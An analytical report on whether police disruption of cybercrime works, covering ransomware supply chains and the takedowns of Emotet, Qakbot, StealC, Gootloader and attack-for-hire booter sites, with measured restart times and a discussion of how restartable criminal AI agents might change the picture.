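# Does disruption still work against criminal operations run by AI agents that can be restarted?

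## What does it mean to disrupt a criminal operation?

In policing, disruption means acting to stop or slow a criminal operation, or to make it harder or more expensive to run, whether or not a court convicts anyone. Police forces and technology companies rely on it against online crime because many of the people responsible live in countries that will not arrest or extradite them. So investigators seize servers, close criminal markets, freeze money and clean infected computers. A takedown is a disruption that seizes or disables an operation's servers, domains or software.

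Much of a disruption's value comes from forcing the operator to replace what he lost. Until he has found, bought or rebuilt it, he attacks fewer people. Restart time is how long the operation takes to return to working order after the disruption, and restart cost is what the operator must spend to get there. AI agents could change both. If a program can do part of a crew's work, the operator can restore that part from a backup instead of recruiting and training someone.

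### How a ransomware operation fits together

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Most gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it on a "leak site". One attack can involve several criminals who have never met.

Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, worked at the first step, finding ways into company networks and selling them to ransomware groups, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. He charged up to $1,000 for a network plus a percentage of the profits, ITPro reported in *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. His buyers encrypted the victims' data and demanded ransoms, sometimes tens of millions of dollars. Two of at least eight confirmed victims paid about $1.5 million between them. Police in Rome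 arrested him, and a US court sentenced him to 81 months in prison in March 2026.

*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA), describes the wider trade. Criminals usually gather access in bulk, by scanning for unpatched devices, guessing passwords or running malware that steals them, and sort through it afterwards, rather than choosing a company first and then breaking in. Most stolen logins cost under $100. Access brokers such as Volkov buy these in quantity, test them, look up how much each company is worth and resell the best for thousands of dollars.

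Access can also come from a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. The controller sends instructions from a command server. Some botnets run on a loader, malware that installs other malware, often for paying customers. Loaders such as Emotet and Trickbot gave early ransomware crews large numbers of victims to choose from. By 2023 the NCSC and NCA were seeing fewer of these loaders, because stolen passwords and vulnerable devices were easier to get.

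The buyer is usually an affiliate, a criminal who does the hands-on work of an attack inside the victim's network, using a ransomware group's tools, and shares the proceeds with the group. The group rents him the ransomware through a web portal, along with a channel for negotiating and space on its leak site. Competition for affiliates has pushed the group's share down. The British agencies wrote that it had been about 45% until recently. By 2025 Qilin, then a dominant group, was leaving affiliates 80% to 85% of each ransom and keeping 15% to 20% for itself, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026).

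All of this needs servers, which criminals often rent from bulletproof hosting firms. These firms ignore or obstruct complaints and police requests. Europol describes chains of sub-leases across several countries, so that a legal request may reach only an intermediary who holds little data. The last stage is the cash-out, which turns the proceeds into money the offender can spend. Victims pay in cryptocurrency. The criminals split it up and pass it through mixing services, which blend many people's coins to hide where they came from, and then through an exchange that makes few checks on its customers. *Hit 'Em Where it Hurts*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how ransomware groups put part of their income back into command servers and bulletproof hosting.

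Most links in this long chain have substitutes, so it is less fragile than it looks. An affiliate who loses one broker can buy from another, and a few closed groups do nearly everything themselves. Police look for a chokepoint, which is a resource that many operations need, few suppliers provide and offenders cannot quickly replace.

### Kinds of intervention and how they work

The main interventions differ in what they force an operator to replace.

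| Intervention | What investigators or companies do | What the operator must replace |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing servers | Take the machines, or make the host switch them off | Servers, and any data without a backup |
| Seizing or redirecting domains | Take over the internet names that infected machines look up, so that their traffic reaches a harmless server (a "sinkhole") | Domain names, and contact with the infected machines |
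| Removing malware | Clean the victims' computers | The infected machines themselves |
| Arrest | Detain staff, brokers or affiliates | People, and whatever only they knew |
| Sanctions | Name individuals, freeze their assets and restrict their travel | Partners who will still deal with them |
| Infiltration | Enter the operation secretly to watch it, copy its records or sabotage it | Its secrecy, once the operator finds out |
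| Freezing money | Block or seize cryptocurrency | Working funds |

Removing capacity is the most direct of the four ways these actions can work. A botnet with fewer machines sends less malware, and a gang without money cannot pay its staff. In early 2022 the head of the Conti ransomware group appears to have left with most of the wage fund, and the group told its members it was disbanding for a time. Police had not frozen the group's money, but the effect was what a freeze is meant to achieve.

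Disruption can make each attack less worthwhile while leaving the operation able to work. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* draws on situational crime prevention here, the theory that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward. Taking down a leak-site server adds effort. Freezing cryptocurrency cuts the reward, and so does giving victims a free decryption tool, because they then have no reason to pay until the gang rewrites its software.

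Disruption can also deter people who have lost nothing to it. When police arrest or publicly name an offender, his associates learn that police know more than they had assumed. One officer interviewed by Meurs and colleagues thought that this uncertainty accounts for much of the deterrent effect. The effect should be weaker on someone who never leaves a country that will not extradite him.

Distrust damages criminal operations because criminals have no courts to enforce their bargains and depend on reputation. When the FBI seized the websites of the Hive ransomware group in January 2023, it also obtained communication records and information on 250 affiliates. *How Offensive Action is Countering Ransomware*, by the security firm Intel 471, reports that several forum accounts linked to Hive went inactive within a day of the announcement. The firm judged that affiliates were unlikely to work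 with such a compromised group again. Even if Hive had rented new servers, its affiliates would still have wondered what the FBI knew about them.

### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement occurs when crime moves after an intervention. The crime may move to another place, as when a gang rents servers abroad, or to another time, as when a gang pauses its activity for some months. It may also move to another method or type of victim. In offender displacement, the original criminals stop and others take over their business.

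*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tracked three malware operations for a year using download records from 12 million users of a security company's products. In November 2015, police in Moscow acted against the operators of Dyre, malware that stole banking details. Activity by Upatre, the loader that installed Dyre, fell sharply. Over the following months, Upatre's download sites shifted from .com and .ms addresses towards .ru and .net, and its operators used email services less and automatically generated domain names more.

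Their data could not show whether one criminal had replaced another, which is a serious gap in studying ransomware. Google Cloud reports that police action and infighting removed or badly weakened LockBit, ALPHV, Basta and RansomHub. Qilin and Akira took their place, and the number of victims on leak sites reached a record in 2025.

Offenders may also react with defiance, attacking more because they resent the intervention. Dridex, another of the three operations, became more active during a 60-day sinkhole campaign against it. Ife and colleagues think this fits defiance, though they concede they can only speculate about motives.

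The opposite of displacement is a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among people or places that the intervention didn't target. Other offenders may fear that they are next, or may have depended on the same supplier. After police closed Archetyp Market, a large online drug market, in June 2025, two other big markets shut down on their own. Europol suggests that their administrators may have chosen to disappear with users' money rather than risk seizure. In July a new market opened with almost 42,000 listings, and had about 64,000 by the end of November. An evaluation of Archetyp alone would have missed both the closures and the new market.

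### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it plans and carries out steps towards a goal. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) stress in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that the model and the tooling around it are separate. In a coding agent, for instance, the developer trains the model to include commands in its output, such as an instruction to write a file. The surrounding program gives the model relevant material, searches its output for commands, carries them out and then repeats the cycle.

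Orchestration software is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same program can work with different models. A criminal agent also needs a playbook, which is the written or coded procedure the operation follows. It needs credentials too, which are the passwords, keys and accounts that let it use a model, rent a server or enter a victim's network.

Orchestration software and playbooks are ordinary files, so an operator with a backup can have them running on a new machine as soon as he has one. He can back up the model in the same way only if it is open-weight, which means that anyone who has downloaded it can run it without the developer's continuing permission, given enough computing power. A commercial model normally stays on its developer's computers, and the criminal uses it through an account that the developer can close.

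Credentials are harder to classify. They are easy to copy, but a backup gives little protection, because once a company changes a password or cancels a key, every copy is useless. The private key to a cryptocurrency wallet is an exception because no issuer can cancel it. Police have to seize the coins or wait for them to reach an exchange that will cooperate.

Cybercriminals were already copying software before AI agents arrived. The source code of one ransomware family, Dharma, went on sale for as little as $2,000, and leaks made the code of LockBit 3.0 and Conti available to anyone. The NCSC and NCA observed that such leaks rarely hurt the original authors for long, since they can easily start again under another name. Conti also gave its salaried operators written procedures, but it still needed people to follow them. An AI agent could do some of that work and, like the code, be copied.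 Hughes and colleagues call the extreme version a "Stand-Alone Complex", a whole cybercrime gang in a box that one person could run, and they offer it as an upper bound on what might happen. That person, unlike the software, could be deterred, and would still need servers, working accounts, a way to get paid and, if dealing with other criminals, a reputation.

### Measuring activity and measuring effect

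In its work on ransomware in 2022 and 2023, the US Justice Department aimed to open a case or take some other action within 72 hours on 65% of reported incidents, and to increase seizures and forfeitures by 10%. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Strategy to Combat and Respond* (2024) concluded that the department's measures did not capture how effective its disruptions were. Arrests, seized servers and press releases don't capture this either, because they record what the police did.

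Police can disrupt a network's servers without stopping its attacks for long. In July 2025 police from 19 countries acted against NoName057(16), a pro-Russian network that floods websites with traffic to knock them offline. They disrupted more than 100 servers, searched 24 houses and issued nine arrest warrants, two of which they carried out. Activity declined at first, but the network "quickly" recovered its capability and resumed its attacks, according to Europol.

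The NCA counts a disruption when a criminal organisation is "unable to operate at usual levels of activity", as quoted in The Record's *UK urged to get on forward foot with ransomware*. This definition focuses on effect but doesn't specify how long the drop in activity must last. Victim losses, the volume of attacks, restart time and the operation's capacity after it returns together give a fuller picture.

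Ransomware losses are hard to measure. Victims reported $59.6 million in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2023, but that total excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work. It also omits losses from victims who gave no figure or reported directly to a field office. Volkov's known victims alone lost about $9.2 million, or about 15% of the total, which suggests that many losses go unreported.

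Leak sites give a running count of attacks, but they mostly omit victims who paid. If fewer victims pay, more names appear even when the number of attacks stays the same, so the 2025 record may partly reflect victims who were better prepared and didn't pay.

Meurs and colleagues used leak sites to follow 17 groups through a police or government intervention. Eight carried on, seven stopped and two took new names. Those that carried on usually listed fewer victims than before. This is encouraging, but police tend to pick groups with many victims, and a group at its peak may be about to decline anyway. Ransomware brands are also short-lived. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average strain lasted 265 days in 2020 and only 70 in 2022. Some of the seven might have stopped anyway, or returned under names that nobody connected with them.

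Judging a disruption requires looking at both how long an operation takes to restart and how much capacity it has afterward. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues judge an intervention by its severity, its scope, how long it lasts, how easily criminals can reverse it, and the signal it sends. Police took down the ransomware group LockBit in 2024. The group tried several times to come back in 2025 and released a new version of its ransomware that September, but it also suffered a data breach in May, and its number of victims fell significantly. LockBit had restarted without regaining its earlier capacity, though the breach makes it hard to say how much of the decline the police caused.

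## What happened after botnets such as Emotet and Qakbot were taken down?

Police and companies have been taking down botnets since at least 2008, which has produced a long record of how criminals restart. A botnet's "return" can mean that the malware reappears under its old name, that its operators carry on with other tools, or that the malware and its operators disappear but other criminals do the same harm.

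### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware that stole banking details, and its operators later turned it into a loader for hire. It ran on several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Some servers controlled infected computers, others spread the malware or served paying customers, and the operators had designed the network to survive a takedown. The NCA and its partners spent nearly two years mapping the network before police acted against it on 26 January 2021, according to WiredGov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021).

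Computers infected with Emotet fetched updates from its operators' servers, so police replaced the malware on those servers with their own file for the computers to download. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that the file cut each computer off from the operators but left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that Emotet appeared to have infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. On 25 April 2021, police removed Emotet itself from the infected machines, which effectively wiped out the botnet, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

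On 14 November 2021 the security researcher Luca Ebach noticed that TrickBot, another loader, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected. TrickBot had also been the target of a takedown in 2020, but its operators began reviving it within a few weeks, according to Dark Reading's *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary*. This let them supply Emotet with its first new victims. Some of those computers may have originally caught TrickBot from Emotet, since the police file did not remove TrickBot.

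Emotet's customers may also have wanted it back. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers at AdvIntel, a security firm, who believe Conti's operators played a large part in its return. Conti had relied on Emotet to gain initial access to victims' networks.

The price of new servers probably doesn't explain Emotet's long absence. *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (Vumetric, 2021) reports that the NCA found the group had moved $10.5 million through one virtual currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure over the same period. Buying all of that infrastructure again would have cost less than 5% of the money the group moved. Infected computers were probably harder to replace. To get into a network by email, the group had to trick someone there into opening a malicious file, although Emotet could then spread from a few computers to others on the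 same network.

Accounts differ on when the new botnet began sending spam. Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who track Emotet, told The Record that the botnet didn't seem large and was not yet sending any. Unit 42, the research team at security firm Palo Alto Networks, later dated the first large wave of spam to 15 November, one day after Ebach's discovery. In a review covering the period to the end of January 2022, Unit 42 again ranked Emotet among the most prolific malware families. Trend Micro found a significant number of infections in the first quarter of 2022, many of them in Japan.

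But the volume of spam is a poor measure of how much of the botnet had come back. According to Unit 42, one infected computer can send thousands of emails a day, so a few hundred could send hundreds of thousands. In Unit 42's laboratory, newly infected machines started sending spam after 35 to 45 minutes. A botnet with a tiny fraction of the earlier 1.6 million machines could therefore look fully recovered to anyone counting emails.

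Emotet's operators might have been quiet for part of 2021 even without the takedown. They sometimes stopped sending spam, and their longest break before the takedown lasted more than five months, from February to July 2020. But they still had their infected machines after those breaks, whereas when they returned in November 2021 they had to use some of TrickBot's.

The takedown also left much of the group at large. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reported that Ukrainian police raided a residence and identified two Ukrainian citizens who had taken part. Whoever remained released a new version of the malware with different encryption and additional commands.

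### Qakbot

Qakbot also began as banking malware and became a loader. In the first half of 2023, it made up nearly one-third of the loaders that the security firm ReliaQuest observed, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Conti, REvil, Black Basta and other ransomware groups used it to get into companies, and its administrators took a share of the proceeds. The Justice Department, quoted in SC Magazine, said the administrators received fees "corresponding to approximately $58 million in ransoms", so their own income was presumably much smaller. Sophos, however, writes that they reportedly received about $58 million in ransom payments between October 2021 and April 2023.

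On 25 August 2023 the FBI gained access to the Qakbot botnet, including the online panel criminals used to control it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which told infected computers to download a program that uninstalled Qakbot. Like the Emotet file, the program did not remove other malware. The authorities also seized more than 50 servers and about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

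Most accounts of the Qakbot operation mention 700,000 computers, which is how many the malware appeared to have infected. More than 200,000 of them were in the United States. Krebs on Security says the infections took place over the previous year. The FBI probably cleaned fewer than 700,000, because some owners would already have removed the malware or replaced the machine. Krebs on Security reports that tens of thousands of computers were cleaned, while SC Magazine reports that all 700,000 were.

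People connected with Qakbot were sending phishing emails before, during and after the takedown, although Martin Estrada, the US attorney who announced it, said it would prevent Qakbot "from resurrecting". In October 2023 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described a campaign that had begun in early August and was still going. The emails carried Windows shortcut files, which can record details of the computer that made them, and those details matched a computer used in earlier Qakbot campaigns. Opening the files could install Ransom Knight, ransomware that the senders apparently rented from someone else, and Remcos, which gave them remote access to the victim's computer.

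Talos concluded with moderate confidence that the actors behind Qakbot were still active, and that the FBI had reached their command servers but not the systems they used to send email. Talos had not seen them distribute Qakbot itself since the takedown. It called the senders "affiliates" in some places and the actors behind Qakbot in others, so it is unclear how close they were to the developers, who had not been arrested.

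The malware itself seems to have taken longer to return. Others told SecurityWeek they had seen signs that the group was rebuilding its infrastructure, and Jessica Lyons of The Register wrote that the botnet was back three months after the takedown.

In May 2025 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow whom they accuse of leading the group behind Qakbot. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* alleges that he and his partners turned to "spam bombing" after losing the botnet. They signed up an employee for a flood of unwanted email, then tricked staff into giving them access to the company's systems. The indictment alleges that Gallyamov directed such attacks as late as January 2025 and that the group deployed Black Basta and Cactus ransomware. If the allegations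 are true, the takedown forced the group to change its method, but it was still attacking companies 17 months later, without relying on a botnet.

Prosecutors also asked a court to let them keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency seized from Gallyamov. Most of the increase from the $8.6 million seized in 2023 came from the rising price of bitcoin. A second seizure in April 2025 added only about $4 million, at the exchange rate in MalwareTips' *US indicts leader of Qakbot botnet linked to ransomware attacks*.

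### Necurs and the total volume of spam

Necurs, a botnet that distributed TrickBot and other malware, had gone silent before and come back. But it largely disappeared after Microsoft and the security firm Bitsight led a takedown in March 2020. Dark Reading still considered the takedown a success after Emotet returned in November 2021.

By the first test, whether the name returned, Necurs is the best result among these cases. The effect on victims is less clear. Emotet, which also distributed TrickBot, ended its long break in July 2020 and quickly overtook every other threat in its volume of malicious spam, according to Unit 42. Emotet may have done so even if Necurs had still been running. Either way, four months after Necurs disappeared, criminals who wanted to spread malware by email had a very large supplier.

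To find out whether takedowns reduce the total, researchers have to measure all botnets together. Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, did this for spam between 2005 and 2014. They used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody has published or used, so that anything arriving there is spam. It received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million internet addresses. The researchers traced these to 260 internet providers in 60 countries and calculated a weekly figure for each provider:

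W = A / C

Here A is the number of the provider's addresses that sent spam, and C is its number of customers. W, or "wickedness", is an estimate of how common spam-sending computers are among those customers, regardless of botnet.

Their statistical model predicts each provider's W mainly from the week before, with small adjustments for things such as national income and the provider's place in the network. For each of 12 takedowns, they then added one term for the week of the takedown and one for each of the six weeks that followed. These terms measure any change that the rest of the model doesn't predict. Because the model uses logarithms, the total effect is e raised to the sum of the terms, minus 1. For example, a sum of −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

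Six of the 12 takedowns cut spam in the first week. After six weeks only three still showed a fall:

| Takedown | Change in first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Bredolab, October 2010 | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Waledac, March 2010 | Not significant | −3.5% |
| McColo, November 2008 | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Grum, July 2012 | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | −21.7% | +113.8% |

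According to Ife and colleagues, this study found that most takedowns had a minimal effect after six weeks. The estimates are worse than this summary suggests, because in the other nine cases spam was higher after six weeks than the model would otherwise predict.

The takedowns may not have caused the increases. Each happened only once, and the model can't separate its effect from that of anything else that raised spam worldwide in the same weeks. The data also come from a single spam trap, which Edwards and colleagues admit may reflect a few unsophisticated gangs. Still, a takedown could make things worse in some places. After the Grum takedown, spam fell in South America and rose in most other regions, which is consistent with criminals looking for new machines to infect elsewhere.

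Police physically seized servers in the two takedowns that had a large, lasting effect, Bredolab and Rustock. This is weak evidence that seizing servers works, because there were only two such takedowns and both happened close to December 2010, when spam began a long general decline. Edwards and colleagues think better email filters and tighter rules on card payments probably contributed more to that decline than takedowns did.

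The Grum takedown shows why the survival of one botnet and the total amount of spam should be measured separately. On the day Grum shut down, a researcher who had helped organise the takedown told eWEEK that the shutdown should last because the infected machines had no way of finding new servers. In the same article, an analyst at the security company McAfee said that spam usually recovers four to six weeks after a takedown. Both could have been right, since Grum's machines could have stayed cut off while other botnets sent more spam.

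Some operators barely need to restart. In December 2015 police and security companies seized servers and redirected traffic belonging to Dorkbot, a botnet that stole data and spread other malware. Ife and colleagues saw a sharp but brief drop in its network activity and no long-term effect. They suspect the operators had backup servers ready.

### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, European and North American police have repeatedly targeted loaders and related malware in a series of actions called Operation Endgame. In the first round, in May 2024, police arrested four people, took more than 100 servers offline and seized over 2,000 domains, Fortune (2024) reported. The targets included the loaders TrickBot and Bumblebee.

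Police targeted both again a year later, together with Qakbot and DanaBot, another malware operation. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) says the second round was aimed partly at successors of malware that police had already taken down. The authorities took down more than 300 servers and obtained international arrest warrants for 20 people. In the United States, prosecutors charged 16 people over DanaBot, according to Daily Security Review's *Operation Endgame Dismantles 300 Servers in Global Ransomware Infrastructure Crackdown*. Police had evidently not finished with these operations in 2024, and they were now pursuing more of the people behind them as well as the servers.

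In November 2025 the operation targeted other tools that criminals use to get into computers. They included Rhadamanthys, an infostealer (malware that copies passwords and other valuable data), and VenomRAT, which let intruders control a victim's computer remotely. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) reports that 1,025 servers were taken down and the main suspect behind VenomRAT was arrested in Greece. Police also found login data for more than 100,000 cryptocurrency wallets that the thieves had not yet emptied. Victims who learned of this in time could move their money, and that benefit would last even if the malware returned.

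The June 2026 round shows more about restarting, because police had to return to one of its targets within five months. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) lists three kinds of malware: the infostealer StealC, the loader Amadey, and SocGholish, which disguised itself as a browser update. Police neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains. *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* (Witts, 2026) reports that the authorities and their partners also froze more than €41 million in cryptocurrency. By comparison, Endgame had seized €21.2 million in total up to May 2025.

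In November police took StealC down for a second time, dismantling more than 100 of its servers (Greig, 2026, *DOJ*). Some of these servers may have been new and others may have escaped the June action, so the number doesn't show how much the criminals had rebuilt. But less than five months after that action, a substantial operation was running again, or still running.

StealC's customers ran their own servers and did not depend on a shared system. The security firm ESET, which took part in the June action, found 73 separate clusters of StealC servers and 53 of Amadey servers, CyberInsider reports. Police had to find each StealC customer's servers, and any customer they missed could carry on stealing passwords. Emotet's infected machines all took updates from servers that one group controlled, so police could cut them off together.

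The November 2026 round also hit CastleRAT, a remote-control tool, and Gootloader, which had been infecting computers since 2018. Across the three operations, police disrupted 235 servers and 257 domains and exposed 6.4 million stolen credentials (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

Gootloader's operators broke into ordinary WordPress websites and manipulated search results so that malicious sites ranked high. People who clicked on those results could end up downloading the malware, and the operators sold access to infected computers to ransomware groups. The Dutch police (Politie) report in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that the Netherlands and its partners cleaned 681 websites and seized 218 domains.

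Gootloader was smaller than Qakbot, infecting at least 25,000 computers in eight years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Ransomware groups used it against at least 44 victims in the United States, who lost about $28.8 million, an average of roughly $650,000 each. A botnet with few machines can still do great harm, depending on which companies own them, so the number of computers cleaned is a poor measure of the damage prevented.

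Police removed Gootloader from websites and servers, while the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, helped internet providers find and notify the owners of infected computers. Some of those computers may stay infected for months. The operators could also break into other WordPress sites, or into the same ones if their owners have not fixed the original weakness. Three weeks after the action, it is too early to tell whether they will, since Emotet was also inactive three weeks after its takedown.

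### Restart times compared

David Monnier of the security firm Team Cymru told Dark Reading that temporary takedowns are worthwhile if defenders get faster at carrying them out and criminals take longer to recover. The Emotet takedown fell short of that standard. Police spent nearly two years mapping the botnet, which was gone for less than ten months, although they could reuse some of that work. In the table, "restart time" refers to the malware unless otherwise noted.

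| Action | What police or companies seized or disabled | What was left | Restart time | Capacity after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necurs, March 2020 | The botnet's infrastructure | Customers such as TrickBot, which had other suppliers | Had not returned by late 2021 | None seen by then |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Part of the botnet's infrastructure | The operators | Revival began within a few weeks | Enough infected machines to relaunch Emotet in November 2021 |
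| Emotet, January 2021 | Several hundred servers and the link to about 1.6 million computers | Much of the group, and a partner with infected machines | Just under ten months | Heavy spam by January 2022, possibly from far fewer machines |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | More than 50 servers, $8.6 million and the link to infected computers | The developers and the systems for sending phishing emails | About three months; phishing never stopped | Alleged ransomware attacks by other methods until at least January 2025 |
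| StealC, June 2026 | A share of 326 servers and 142 domains | Customers able to run their own servers | Less than five months | More than 100 servers by November 2026 |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | Domains, and control of hundreds of hacked websites | Infected computers that their owners must clean | Not yet known | Not yet known |

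## Do seizures of attack-for-hire websites reduce attacks?

A booter is a website that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic. For $10 to $20 a month, a customer can knock a home connection or an unprotected website offline for five or ten minutes at a time. Most victims seem to be people playing online games, and some teenagers have used booters to disrupt school exams.

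Researchers can measure a takedown's effect better for attack-for-hire websites, known as booters, than for most other online crime. Many booter attacks bounce traffic off misconfigured servers, so researchers can run decoy servers that record the intended victims. About three-quarters of booters also publish a running count of their attacks to attract customers. Police have also redirected seized domains to a warning page run by researchers, who could log everyone still trying to visit.

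### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two rounds of seizures in Operation PowerOFF, a long-running international campaign against booters. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then running. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

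The researchers logged 20.7 million requests to the warning page and used estimates of visits to 94 booter domains from the web analytics firm Similarweb. They had 4.6 million attack records from one network of decoy servers (Hopscotch), 9.8 million from another (AmpPot) and 32.9 million from customers of the security company Netscout. They also visited 207 booters every Monday to record their published counts, and collected forum posts and Telegram messages.

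Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, with a median return time of 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, with a median of 42 hours. The May result partly reflects which operators were still active by then. Nine of those seized in May had already returned once, while many of the less committed operators had quit.

Technical work accounted for little of the delay in May. Once operators had registered a new domain, they took a median of two hours to get a site working, compared with eight hours after the December seizures. Some operators kept spare domains ready, while others waited a few days to see what police would do next. The samples are too small for a reliable statistical comparison, but they suggest that an operator who had decided to carry on could do so within a few hours.

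To estimate the effect on attacks, Vu and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, a model suited to counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. In simplified form:

log(expected attacks in a week) = constant + trend + time of year + d × T

T is 1 during the weeks when the takedown might be having an effect and 0 otherwise. The table converts d to a percentage change in the same way as for the spam takedowns. UDP and TCP are two methods of sending data over the internet, and booters are known mainly for UDP attacks.

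| Data | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Estimated change (95% interval) | Estimated change at Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, UDP | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% (−62% to −3%) | −37% |
| AmpPot, UDP | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% (−63% to −13%) | Not significant |
| Netscout, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% (−26% to −4%) | −18% |
| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | Not significant | −20% |
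| Booters' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | −13% (−20% to −5%) | Not significant |

Vu and colleagues report that attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the December seizures, for at most about six weeks. In the Hopscotch data, attacks then rose above their earlier level. The May seizures had no significant effect in any of the datasets.

Hopscotch and Netscout both recorded falls of about the same size at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown (see the last column of the table). Vu and colleagues therefore treat their December 2022 estimate as an upper bound that may include a holiday lull. They also chose the length of each effect partly by testing which dates fitted best, which tends to make a dip look clearer than if they had fixed the dates in advance.

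Some of the fall was probably real, though. In Netscout's data, both UDP and TCP attacks fell significantly at Christmas 2021. In December 2022 only UDP attacks did, as you would expect if a shortage of attack-for-hire websites was the cause.

The booters' own counts may show when activity rises or falls, but they are a poor guide to how many attacks took place. Their total of 55 million a week is more than 100 times Netscout's. APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023) describes the counts as an accurate reflection of reality, but it also says that the largest sites averaged thousands of attacks a day. A couple of hundred sites at that rate would not come near 55 million a week.

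### Why the customers did not return with the sites

Before the December seizures, the seized domains received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks later, the replacement domains received about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80% to 90%, although these rounded figures imply slightly less.

Seizing a domain takes away the address that customers know. The operator may still have the website's code and the means of launching attacks, so he can register a similar name and reopen the site there. Of the domains that returned after December, 76% closely resembled the old ones. But customers who type in the old address see a police warning and have to find the new one.

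Operators announced their new addresses on Telegram, which helped only the customers who followed their channels. A major directory of booters closed after the December seizures, and search results filled up with news of takedowns and legal warnings. Some operators had erased their records for safety, so customers who found the new site had to register again. Three-quarters of the IP addresses that reached the warning page had connected to only one seized domain. This suggests that many customers had no second supplier in mind, though an IP address doesn't always correspond to one person.

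They were also not very careful. Only about 2% of visits came through a known proxy or VPN, services that hide a visitor's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Some automated customers kept sending requests after the seizure. One, probably a reseller, was still requesting three-hour attacks from a seized site months later.

Police tried to make buyers suspicious of the sites that remained. The UK's National Crime Agency set up fake attack-for-hire sites that showed a warning to anyone who registered. These drew 7,001 visits in two months, mostly in a short burst around the end of December. Forum users later warned one another about the fake sites and talked more about the risk of arrest than users had five years before. Some operators quit, including one who put his source code up for sale, which might have helped someone else start a new site.

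Yet attacks recovered even though the seized sites that returned had little activity. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures and stayed about the same size. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery in self-reported attacks to smaller new booters, none of which became dominant. The seizures did lasting damage to particular businesses, but customers could still buy attacks elsewhere.

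### The December 2018 seizures

On 19 December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), applied a similar model to decoy-server records and found 32% fewer attacks than expected for ten weeks. Vu and colleagues, who include all four researchers from the 2019 paper, later described the recovery in 2018 as taking about six weeks, without explaining the difference.

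*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) reported a less favourable result. The researchers examined traffic at a large internet exchange, where networks connect to one another, and at two internet providers. Traffic to the misconfigured servers fell sharply after the seizures, and at the exchange, traffic to one type of server dropped to less than a quarter of its previous level. But they found no significant fall in the traffic hitting victims or in the number of systems under attack. They concluded that seizing websites leaves the misconfigured servers online for others to use.

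The two studies may have counted different attacks. Collier and colleagues found that the fall was mainly in attacks using LDAP directory servers. Kopp and colleagues counted systems under attack only if the attack used NTP servers, which computers consult to set their clocks, and exceeded one gigabit per second. The cheap attacks they bought to test on their own network averaged about 1.4 gigabits per second, so many ordinary attacks sold by these websites could have fallen below the cut-off. Collier and colleagues also pointed out that Kopp and colleagues compared the weeks before and after the seizures without adjusting for the season. These differences make a real but partial reduction plausible.

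Three days after it was seized, one of the booters that Kopp and colleagues had tested was attracting substantial traffic at a new domain, which its operator had registered six months earlier and left unused. The researchers' old login still worked, so the operator had kept his customer accounts as well as his site.

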